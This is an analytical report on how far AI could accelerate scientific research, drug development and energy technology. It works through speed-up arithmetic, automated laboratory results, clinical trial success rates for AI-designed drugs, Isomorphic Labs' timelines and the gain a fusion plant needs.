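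Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a project's time and experiments take the rest, 1 − f. If AI makes the thinking s times faster, the thinking takes f/s of the original project time and the experiments still take 1 − f. The whole project goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster.

If a ten-year project is half thinking and half experiments, an AI system that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would cut the five years of thinking to less than two days. The experiments would still take five years, so the project would go only about twice as fast.

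| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

Hassabis has suggested that AI tools could make experts 10 or 100 times more efficient. If he means their thinking, a field that spends half its time on experiments would go only about twice as fast, making 20 years of progress in the next ten. Amodei's tenfold acceleration would require thinking to take up at least 90% of research time, unless experiments also get faster, as he expects. No good measurements exist of how much research time goes to thinking across science as a whole, but the share must be close to 100% in mathematics and far lower in drug development, where clinical trials alone take years.

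The formula assumes that thinking and experiments happen in turn. In practice, scientists do a lot of their reading and writing while an experiment runs, and speeding up that work saves no time. The formula also assumes that the project needs the same experiments as before. If AI reduced that need, it could bring much larger gains than the table shows. If choosing experiments well or simulating them cuts their number to a fraction r of the original, the speed-up becomes 1/(r(1 − f) + f/s). For a project that is half thinking, needing only one experiment in ten would raise the speed-up from 2 times to about 20.

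Nobody knows how much AI can reduce the experimental work that research needs. In the TasteVal test, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The same improvement in a laboratory would raise the speedup from 2 times to 4.6 times, though an AI model may well be better at choosing computer runs than experiments on tissue. The reduction was smaller in a chemistry example. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes a model trained on old laboratory records, including failed reactions, that recommended conditions for making new materials. Its recommendations worked 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions that experts chose, so each success took about 12% fewer attempts.

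Simulation can remove whole steps from research. For some purposes, AlphaFold replaced months of work on a protein's structure. But a simulation has to be accurate enough for chemists to trust it. Ding notes that when researchers used AlphaFold 3 to screen newly designed proteins, a substantial proportion of those it passed were false positives, so someone still had to test the designs in a laboratory.

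### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, assumes that AI outperforms people on quality, speed and cost in almost any scientific work done at a computer, and asks what would then hold science back.

He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these to 40. The programme's leaders choose six to make, but the instrument that must measure them has time for only two. Agents that worked 1,000 times faster could propose 10 million compositions, but the programme would still measure only two.

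DeBardeleben identifies four things that stay scarce. The first is selection, since someone has to decide which ideas to test. Ranking ideas one by one can go badly wrong if the best-looking ones all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so he wants laboratories to reserve some experiments for checking assumptions. The second is physical access, because a particle accelerator has limited beam time, samples need preparing, and safety officers need to approve the work. The third is validation, which means establishing what a measurement supports and requires knowing the state of the instrument and the history of the sample. Finally, an institution has to choose which results to act on and take responsibility for the risk.

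He raises the objection that selecting ideas and validating results are largely reasoning, so making reasoning easier should make them easier too. He answers that some inputs do not come from reasoning. A model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made, and it cannot give itself the authority to run a dangerous experiment.

DeBardeleben's point about measurements is hard to dispute. His point about authority is weaker, because institutions can delegate more decisions to AI if it earns their trust, and some companies already do. The ability to choose good experiments may also be scarce only temporarily, given how fast AI has improved at it. DeBardeleben works for a national laboratory, and such laboratories own scarce instruments, so his employer would benefit if he is right. But he admits that they have no advantage in problems that need only a computer and public information.

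### Why more thinkers may not help

The calculations above treat thinking as something AI can speed up almost without limit. Liang doubts that, because new ideas depend on earlier ones.

Liang's model divides a task into E decisions, of which a share ν are novel, meaning that the AI cannot reliably guess what the person in charge would want. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and split the work into pieces the AI can handle. The effort each of these takes grows in proportion to the size of the task, so total human effort is (ν + v + c + d)E, where v, c and d are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and splitting. Better AI lowers v, c and d. In one of Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, a more capable agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. But a task twice as large still takes twice the human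 effort unless ν, v, c and d all fall to zero.

Adding people doesn't solve this, because they have to coordinate. When AI multiplies each person's output, everyone else has more to read and fit together. In Liang's example with 5,000 decisions, the fastest team has 100 people without AI and 18 with AI that makes each person ten times as productive, but the finishing time falls by only 45%. Liang chose how much coordination slows the work, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't predictions about a real laboratory.

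Liang supposes that roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights. If AI speeds up only the routine work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to tenfold, which is why Amodei's compressed century fits Liang's model. But the 90% is an assumption, and at 80% the limit would be fivefold.

The limit also applies only to adding more thinkers. Running a million copies of a model can't shorten a chain of insights in which each depends on the last, but one copy that thinks 100 times faster could get through a year's worth in under four days, as Liang accepts. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes both many copies and faster thinking. In laboratory science, even the faster copy would soon have to wait, because the next insight usually depends on the result of an experiment.

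Liang published his model in March 2026, and later events in mathematics fit it poorly. He assumes that people supply the novel decisions, but OpenAI's model invented the new code in its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and people contributed only the question. Liang allowed for an exception in fields where a computer can verify the answer, and said that AI that keeps learning during a task would be most likely to prove him wrong. His model remains more plausible for biology, where nothing checks a new idea automatically.

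### What automated laboratories achieve

If experiments are the bottleneck, automating them is the obvious remedy. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a chemist working by hand rarely completes more than about ten organic reactions a day, whereas a robot called Adam could start up to 1,000 biology experiments a day. Adam's experiments were much simpler than a typical organic reaction, so the real gain is smaller than a hundredfold.

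The most detailed recent results come from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments there on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA and nutrients. The aim was to find a recipe that produced a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

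In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes, about 200 a day, most of them in four copies. The best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 another group reported in 2025, and a similar recipe yielded 27% more protein per litre. These recipes may not work as well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes on 12 others, it produced visible amounts of six.

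Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed in the main experiment had fundamental flaws. On one plate, the liquids added up to more than the intended volume. On the other, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein could form. The failure rate was low in large part because software rejected invalid designs before they reached the robots. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail this check.

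Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. Early on, results from identical recipes varied by more than 40%, so the staff reformulated several ingredients, which brought the typical figure down to 17%. The biggest improvement came in the fourth of the six rounds, when the staff had just supplied better DNA and bacterial extract. In the same round, GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the rival group's paper. Because these changes coincided, nobody can tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5's reasoning.

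OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), which announced the results in February, described iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. The timings partly support this. Each reaction usually had to incubate for 20 hours, so six rounds required only about five days of waiting, yet they took six months. The first three rounds took about four months and the last three took two, though both sets used almost the same number of plates. Most of the delay therefore came from things people can improve, such as running hundreds of plates through shared machines and finding new ingredients. An experiment that has to run for a year would leave much less to improve. Cheaper thinking would not save much money either, since Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, make up most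 of the cost of an automated laboratory.

Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, would presumably design better experiments, but self-driving laboratories seldom fail because of the choice of experiment. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review, finds that they fail more often because of physical problems, such as clogged dispensers, mixtures that set too early and instruments that drift out of calibration. They also succeed less often when the target is harder. A-Lab, an automated system for making inorganic materials, produced 36 of the 57 materials it attempted in 17 days, according to corrected figures in *AI for Science in Space* (2026).

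The worst faults in an automated lab are the ones nobody notices. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) distinguishes a machine that reports an error from one that keeps running with its calibration off. A scientist at the bench might spot the second fault, but someone supervising remotely sees only logs and readings. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that in a closed loop the damage also spreads, because the software treats the bad data as a real result and uses it to choose the next experiments. If a robot fails to add an ingredient, for example, the model can wrongly learn that a good recipe doesn't work.

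DeBardeleben thinks closed-loop laboratories will help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised. Mixing liquids in wells is an ideal case. Fieldwork, one-off astronomical events and experiments at large shared facilities are much harder to automate.

### Whether research as a whole has sped up

Faster research may not bring faster progress if, as Smith worries, ideas are getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that they are. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. For decades the number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Bloom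 and colleagues found similar declines across a wide range of industries, products and companies.

The same pattern appears in the US economy as a whole. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, cite Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research effort, measured as spending adjusted for wages, has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Over that time, total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, has grown at a constant or falling rate.

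Ekerdt and Wu think part of the explanation is the fall in researchers' average ability that Smith cited. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. To test whether this growth drew in less able people, they looked at people who changed jobs. Those who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. They used such comparisons and the widening spread of earnings to estimate that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The main cause was the expansion of college education. In the latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data to 2021, they conclude that the true decline in productivity is half as large as earlier studies suggested.

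That still leaves a large decline, and the method depends on how well earnings reflect research ability. Patents offer a partial check. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able.

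Economists also disagree about whether research productivity is falling. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure it and notes that they don't rise and fall together. If Bloom and colleagues are broadly right that productivity is falling, some of any gain from AI will only offset the decline.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest study of AI's effect on science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, and later extended it with data up to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. The model scored 0.875 when checked against the judgement of human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They applied it to 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and it identified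 310,957 that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and came to lead a research project 1.37 years sooner. The gap in output is much larger than the 2.5% rise in papers per researcher associated with AlphaFold, and much of it probably reflects which scientists take up AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

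Hao and colleagues measured breadth by turning each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI. The AI papers were 4.63% less spread out, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working around a popular result without building on each other's work. Hao and colleagues attribute the clustering mainly to data, since AI is most useful where data is already plentiful.

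The comparison shows that AI papers are more alike than other papers, which doesn't establish their claim that AI is shrinking the range of topics science studies. Fewer than one paper in 100 used AI over the whole period, so the range of science as a whole may hardly have changed. Most of the data comes from before chatbots, and the method misses anyone who used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract. The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that AI could raise output without advancing understanding, but it is weak evidence about what agents will do.

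Other research suggests that the effect depends on how scientists use AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are on average more novel and more cited, especially when researchers adapt the technique to their own field. Both findings can be true if each paper combines ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same areas. The direction of the effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI draws scientists towards familiar subjects by making work on them easier, and only highly capable AI makes it worthwhile to explore unfamiliar ones.

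None of these studies measures whether discoveries are arriving faster. The closest evidence from 2026 is the burst of new records for the largest networks, a puzzle that needs no experiments. According to OpenAI's figures on its own research, which DeBardeleben summarises, by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday, and the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. More computing power may explain some of the rise in experiments, and these figures measure work done rather than discoveries. For laboratory science, the best evidence is still the growth in research on proteins whose structures AlphaFold supplied, but by 2024 that growth had not led to a measurable rise in published tests of potential drugs.

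## Medicine: what could reach patients by 2041

Hassabis was most confident about medicine. He told Fortune that in 10 to 15 years "medicine won't look like it does today". Drug development depends on slow experiments more than most research does. A new drug now spends about 10 years in human trials and regulatory review, so most of the drugs approved by 2041 will have to enter trials by the end of 2031.

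### From target to approval

Developers usually start with a target, most often a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is potent and stable. In the preclinical stage, researchers test the molecule on cells and animals. Getting from a target to the first human trial often takes three to six years, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*.

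Phase 1 trials then test mainly for safety, Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials measure its benefit in large groups. If the results are good, the developer applies to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated how often drugs passed each of these stages between 2014 and 2023. The data cover 10,954 programmes, each testing one drug for one disease.

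| Stage | Main question | Share that pass | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical | Is there a molecule worth trying in people? | Not in Chancellor's data | Faster discovery |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and how does the body handle it? | 47.3% | More drugs seem to pass |
| Phase 2 | Does it show signs of working? | 28.0% | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | Does it help a large group of patients? | 55.0% | Too few results to judge |
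| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91.8% | Regulators have begun to use AI themselves |

Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, so about one drug in 15 that enters Phase 1 reaches the market.

Clinical trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives the median length of clinical development as 10 years in 2025. Much of that time goes on finding patients. The median trial took more than 16 months to enrol its participants, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). At that pace, recruitment for three consecutive trials would take four years. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials also grew by three months.

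Estimates of the average cost of developing a drug range from $879 million to $2.6 billion, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the three phases of trials at 10.8 years and $670.8 million on average, including the cost of failures. Fewer than 5% of cancer drugs get through all three phases.

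Hassabis told Fortune that it takes 10 years on average to get from understanding a target to a market-ready drug, and that about 10% of drugs succeed. Both figures are too favourable. The trials and review alone now take ten years, and the earlier work brings the total to between 13 and 16. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, gives a similar range of 11 to 16 years from the first patent filing or the first human subject to launch.

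The 10% comes from a 2014 study, which found that 10.4% of drugs entering Phase 1 reached the market. Chancellor notes that later updates lowered this to 9.6%, then 7.9%, then 6.7%. Hassabis seemed to apply the figure to the whole process from drug target to market. The success rate for that whole process must be lower still, because many projects never produce a molecule fit to test in people. So drug development is even less efficient than he said, which strengthens his case for changing it but makes his timetable harder to meet.

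Hassabis claimed a thousandfold gain only in the search for molecules. With trials this long, the process as a whole would speed up much less. If AI cut everything before the first trial from 4.5 years to nothing, a drug that would have taken 14.5 years would still take 10, which is 1.45 times as fast. His target for the discovery stage is ambitious but far below a factor of 1,000. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he said he wanted to cut discovery to "a matter of months" within a couple of years.

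### What Isomorphic's design engine predicts

Besides a protein's shape, chemists need to know where a molecule will attach, how tightly it will hold, and whether the body will absorb it and clear it safely. About two years after Isomorphic started work, Hassabis estimated in an interview that the company needed about six more breakthroughs as large as AlphaFold (Dunn, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*).

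In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs described some of its progress in a 27-page technical report on its drug design engine, IsoDDE. The report covers four kinds of prediction:

- **How a protein and a small molecule fit together.** On the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Dubach (2026) gives the scores as 50% and 23%.
- **How tightly they bind.** IsoDDE's estimates were more accurate than those of the best physics simulations, which take far longer and cost more.
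- **Where a drug could attach.** IsoDDE finds pockets on a protein from its amino-acid sequence alone. Some pockets open only when a molecule binds, and these are still hard to find. IsoDDE scored 0.17 out of 1 on them, against 0.10 for an established tool.
- **How an antibody grips its target.** Across 334 difficult cases, IsoDDE produced a highly accurate prediction 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3.

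These gains matter because new drugs often involve proteins and molecules unlike any that chemists have studied. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building an open version of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic has kept the system private, so other scientists can't test it as thoroughly as they tested AlphaFold. They also don't know how much its performance depends on private data from drug companies, although Gabriele Corso, who co-developed a rival model, doubts that such data were essential.

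General-purpose models have begun to design new proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, OpenAI showed that its GPT-6 models could do this by reasoning and writing code. Designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed signs of binding to five different targets in laboratory tests, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

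An 11% success rate is useful at this stage because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had the same independent chance, a batch of 30 would have about a 97% chance of containing at least one that bound. But a protein that binds is only a starting point. It may bind too weakly, provoke an immune reaction or have no effect on the disease.

That last problem applies to IsoDDE as much as to AlphaFold. Isomorphic appears to recognise it, since it plans to spend part of its latest funding on models of biology and on understanding how diseases work.

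### When Isomorphic expected to test its drugs on people

In the interview with Dunn, Hassabis hoped to have drugs in clinical trials within three to five years, or between about 2026 and 2028. Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* reported that at Davos in January 2025 he hoped for an earlier start, with AI-designed drugs "in clinical trials by the end of the year", and added, "That's the plan". In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Isomorphic's president regarded human trials as the next big milestone.

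No trial began that year. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He was more guarded in the Fortune interview, where he said Isomorphic would "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of the year if early preclinical tests of some cancer drugs succeeded. In the spring Max Jaderberg, now the company's president, said it was preparing for human trials but gave no firm date, according to Mugglehead.

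In May, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical work, which Isomorphic had since begun (Quartz, 2026). He may well have confused the two terms, but he gave this explanation about 16 months after the original statement, when the date he had given had already passed.

On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. The company reported "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology, "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gave no date for a trial. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) noted that none of its drugs had entered trials. It put the total raised at more than $7.7 billion and the company's estimated value at $50 billion. Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026) ranked this round and the $2.1 billion round in May as the two largest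 in biotechnology that year.

Two days later Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with the drug company MSD. By early December there was no news of a trial filing, so Isomorphic will probably miss its second deadline too. A trial in 2027 would still fall within the three to five years that Hassabis originally gave. The delay is therefore better evidence that his later forecasts were too optimistic than that the company's science has problems, but it shows how easily a year or two can pass before clinical trials begin.

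### Rentosertib, the AI-designed drug in Phase 3

Other companies are years ahead of Isomorphic in clinical trials. The most informative example is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which lung scarring makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico's software analysed data from patients' tissue, picked a protein called TNIK as the target, and generated molecules to block it. The work from finding the target to refining the molecule took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

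*Redefining drug discovery* describes the Phase 2a trial, which involved 71 patients at 21 sites in China. They took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients generally tolerated the drug well. Doctors also measured how much air each patient could forcibly breathe out. According to the trial's report in Nature Medicine, this volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on the placebo.

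An improvement is encouraging because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The true average change could plausibly be a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres in the 60-milligram group, and between a loss of 116 and a gain of 76 in the placebo group. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that develops over years.

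A Phase 3 trial should settle the matter. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* announced its start in September 2026, and Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030. Insilico first gave the drug to volunteers in late 2021, so the clinical stage would last about eight years. AI would then have saved roughly three years before the trials and little, if any, time during them.

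### How AI drugs have done as a group

Several other AI drugs have failed or stalled. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists three cases from 2023 and 2024. Recursion Pharmaceuticals found that its drug REC-994 had limited efficacy, Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type did little, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug gave disappointing results. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics had identified using AI, got no further than an early trial.

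Companies can also drop a drug that has passed its safety test. Exscientia and Sumitomo developed DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but development ended after Phase 1 despite a good safety record. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions can reflect competition or business strategy rather than a flaw in the molecule. Conventional drugs fail for all these reasons too, so individual failures are weak evidence about whether AI improves a drug's chances of success.

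The most widely cited estimate of how often drugs from AI-focused companies succeed in trials comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined 75 compounds that these companies had taken into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises their results. Of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results, 21 succeeded (about 87%). Only four of 10 succeeded in Phase 2, which is close to the normal rate.

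*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the pattern to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests the idea behind the drug, so even a well-made molecule will fail if its target has little to do with the disease. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that AlphaFold moved the bottleneck from determining proteins' shapes to understanding their roles.

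There are other explanations for the Phase 1 results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results come from the companies themselves, which use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. In Chancellor's data, more than 75% of all drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, but the rate later fell below 40%, partly because companies began looking for early signs of effectiveness and dropping weak drugs sooner. A company that used Phase 1 only as a safety check would therefore report a higher pass rate without having better drugs.

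The Phase 2 figure is too imprecise to be evidence for or against AI. With four successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

A newer comparison from the IQVIA Institute controls for some of these problems by looking only at small companies. In the latest three-year period, 75% of their AI-enabled drugs passed Phase 1, a substantially higher share than for similar companies' other drugs, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Their Phase 2 results were about the same as everyone else's. This is mildly encouraging, because if AI had only helped weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2. But the sample is small, and Roland found no improvement in success rates across the industry.

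### How many drugs Isomorphic could produce by 2041

Hassabis told Fortune that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes and planned "to eventually go to hundreds". A rough calculation shows how many of them could reach patients by 2041.

Suppose Isomorphic puts either 17 or 200 drugs into trials from 2027 through 2031, and the same number in each five-year period after that. Suppose also that either 10% or 30% of them succeed, and that trials and review take either 10 years, as they do now, or five.

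| Drugs entering trials every five years | Success rate | Approved by end of 2036, 10-year trials | Approved by end of 2041, 10-year trials | Approved by end of 2036, 5-year trials | Approved by end of 2041, 5-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 17 | 30% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 200 | 30% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The table uses the same development time for every drug, but an early success could win approval before the end of 2036, and some drugs that enter trials in 2031 would miss 2041. The rows for 200 drugs are also optimistic, because they require a company that has never run a human trial to start trials of 40 new drugs a year.

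A success rate of 10% is plausible. If 75% of Isomorphic's drugs passed Phase 1, as in the IQVIA figures, and the rest of the process went at average rates, 10.6% would reach the market. Reaching 30% would be much harder. Even if 87.5% passed Phase 1, the share passing Phase 2 would have to rise from 28% to 68%, and nobody has shown that AI can do that. Much of Isomorphic's work is also on cancer, where the overall success rate is 4.7%.

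The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025 and expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years. At 75 a year, the world would get 1,125 new drugs from 2027 to 2041. With 200 drugs, a 10% success rate and present trial times, Isomorphic would add less than 2% to that total. In the most favourable case, it would add about 11%. One company's pipeline is therefore very unlikely to transform medicine through the number of new drugs alone.

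The effect would be much larger if the whole industry improved. If 30% of the drugs entering trials from 2027 succeeded, instead of 6.7%, the industry would eventually produce about 335 new drugs a year instead of 75. If trials take 10 years, most of the increase would come after 2036, which falls within Hassabis's window. But this again depends on far more drugs passing Phase 2.

Counting drugs also leaves out how much each one matters. A single drug that stopped Alzheimer's disease would change medicine more than 50 new versions of existing treatments would. AI could also change how doctors diagnose disease and choose treatments without any new drugs, so Hassabis's prediction could come true in ways the table doesn't measure.

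### Whether trials could become shorter

The COVID-19 vaccines, Amodei's example of fast approval, took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation. Vaccines approved in the previous five years had taken a median of nine years and four months (FDAnews, 2021). Developers could also save some time in less urgent cases by recruiting patients faster and shortening the gaps between trials. But halving recruitment time would save only about two years across three trials.

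Hassabis described a more ambitious plan on the 20VC podcast. AI would simulate parts of human metabolism and help match patients to drugs. Once perhaps a dozen AI drugs had completed the whole process, regulators could check the models' predictions against the actual results and might then drop some steps. According to Hvylya's *Hassabis outlines a two step strategy for AI to transform drug discovery*, he thinks they could eventually skip animal testing and speed up dose-finding trials.

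The order of events is a problem for his forecast. In 2023, 67 AI-discovered compounds were in trials, mostly in Phases 1 and 2. If 10% of them succeed, about seven will be approved, many not until the 2030s. A track record of a dozen approvals may therefore arrive too late to help drugs that need to enter trials by 2031. Hassabis also expected the complete design engine to take five to 10 years, which means 2031 to 2036 if counted from 2026. Drugs that depended on the finished engine would mostly miss 2041 unless trials had already become shorter. Eliminating animal tests would do little to shorten the 10-year clinical stage, because most of those tests come before it.

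Regulators have started to adapt to AI. Roland reports that the FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, and that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer. These changes may speed up paperwork and review, but they don't reduce the time it takes to see whether a drug prevents a second heart attack or slows a disease over several years.

### Personalised medicine

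Choosing patients who are likely to respond to a drug could shorten trials and would also bring personalised medicine closer. Many drugs help some people and do nothing for others, often for genetic reasons. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients, its average effect in a trial that takes everyone is a quarter of its effect on those who respond. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect, so this trial has to be about 16 times as large as one that enrols only responders.

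If AI could identify those people from their genes, a trial that needed 1,600 patients could need only 100. The developer would have to screen about 400 people to find them, which is still a large saving. The benefit depends entirely on how accurately AI can predict who will respond, and that requires the knowledge of disease that Phase 2 failures show is missing. Chancellor notes that companies already select patients this way in some trials, yet overall success rates have continued to fall. Developers may also be taking on harder diseases, which would lower those rates.

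A treatment designed for one person cannot be tested in a large trial. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave an infant with a rare and often fatal metabolic disorder a gene-editing treatment that they and their colleagues had designed for his mutation in about six months. The FDA later outlined a route for approving such treatments when the cause of the disease is known, there is good reason to expect the treatment to work, and the first few patients improve. If regulators approve the method instead of requiring separate tests of each version, many people could receive individual treatments well before 2041. So far the approach suits diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Heart disease, diabetes and most cancers have many causes, so personalised medicine for them will probably still mean choosing among drugs that have been through ordinary trials.

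## Energy, materials and space travel

New energy technologies have to compete on price and need factories, power stations and grids that take years to build, although they don't need clinical trials. Hassabis mentioned solar panels, batteries and fusion to Fortune. The first two are already on sale and getting cheaper, but nobody sells electricity from fusion yet.

### What a fusion plant has to achieve

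Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as the sun does. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to become a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons come loose from their atoms. It then has to stay above 100 million degrees Celsius without touching the reactor walls. A tokamak uses powerful magnets to hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber.

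Physicists measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma. A Q above 1 means more energy comes out of the plasma than goes in. According to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), only the National Ignition Facility in California has achieved this, using lasers instead of magnets. Shankland works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of MIT in 2018 and is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives SPARC's predicted output as 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power, with a gain above 10.

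A power plant needs a Q well above 1. Suppose it turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heaters draw 2 megawatts of electricity for each megawatt they deliver to the plasma. For each megawatt delivered, the plant generates 0.4(Q + 1) megawatts of electricity. At a Q of 1 it would generate 0.8 megawatts, less than half of what the heaters draw. It would generate enough to run the heaters at a Q of 4. At a Q of 10 it would generate 4.4 megawatts and have 2.4 left after running the heaters, and the pumps and magnet cooling would use some of that.

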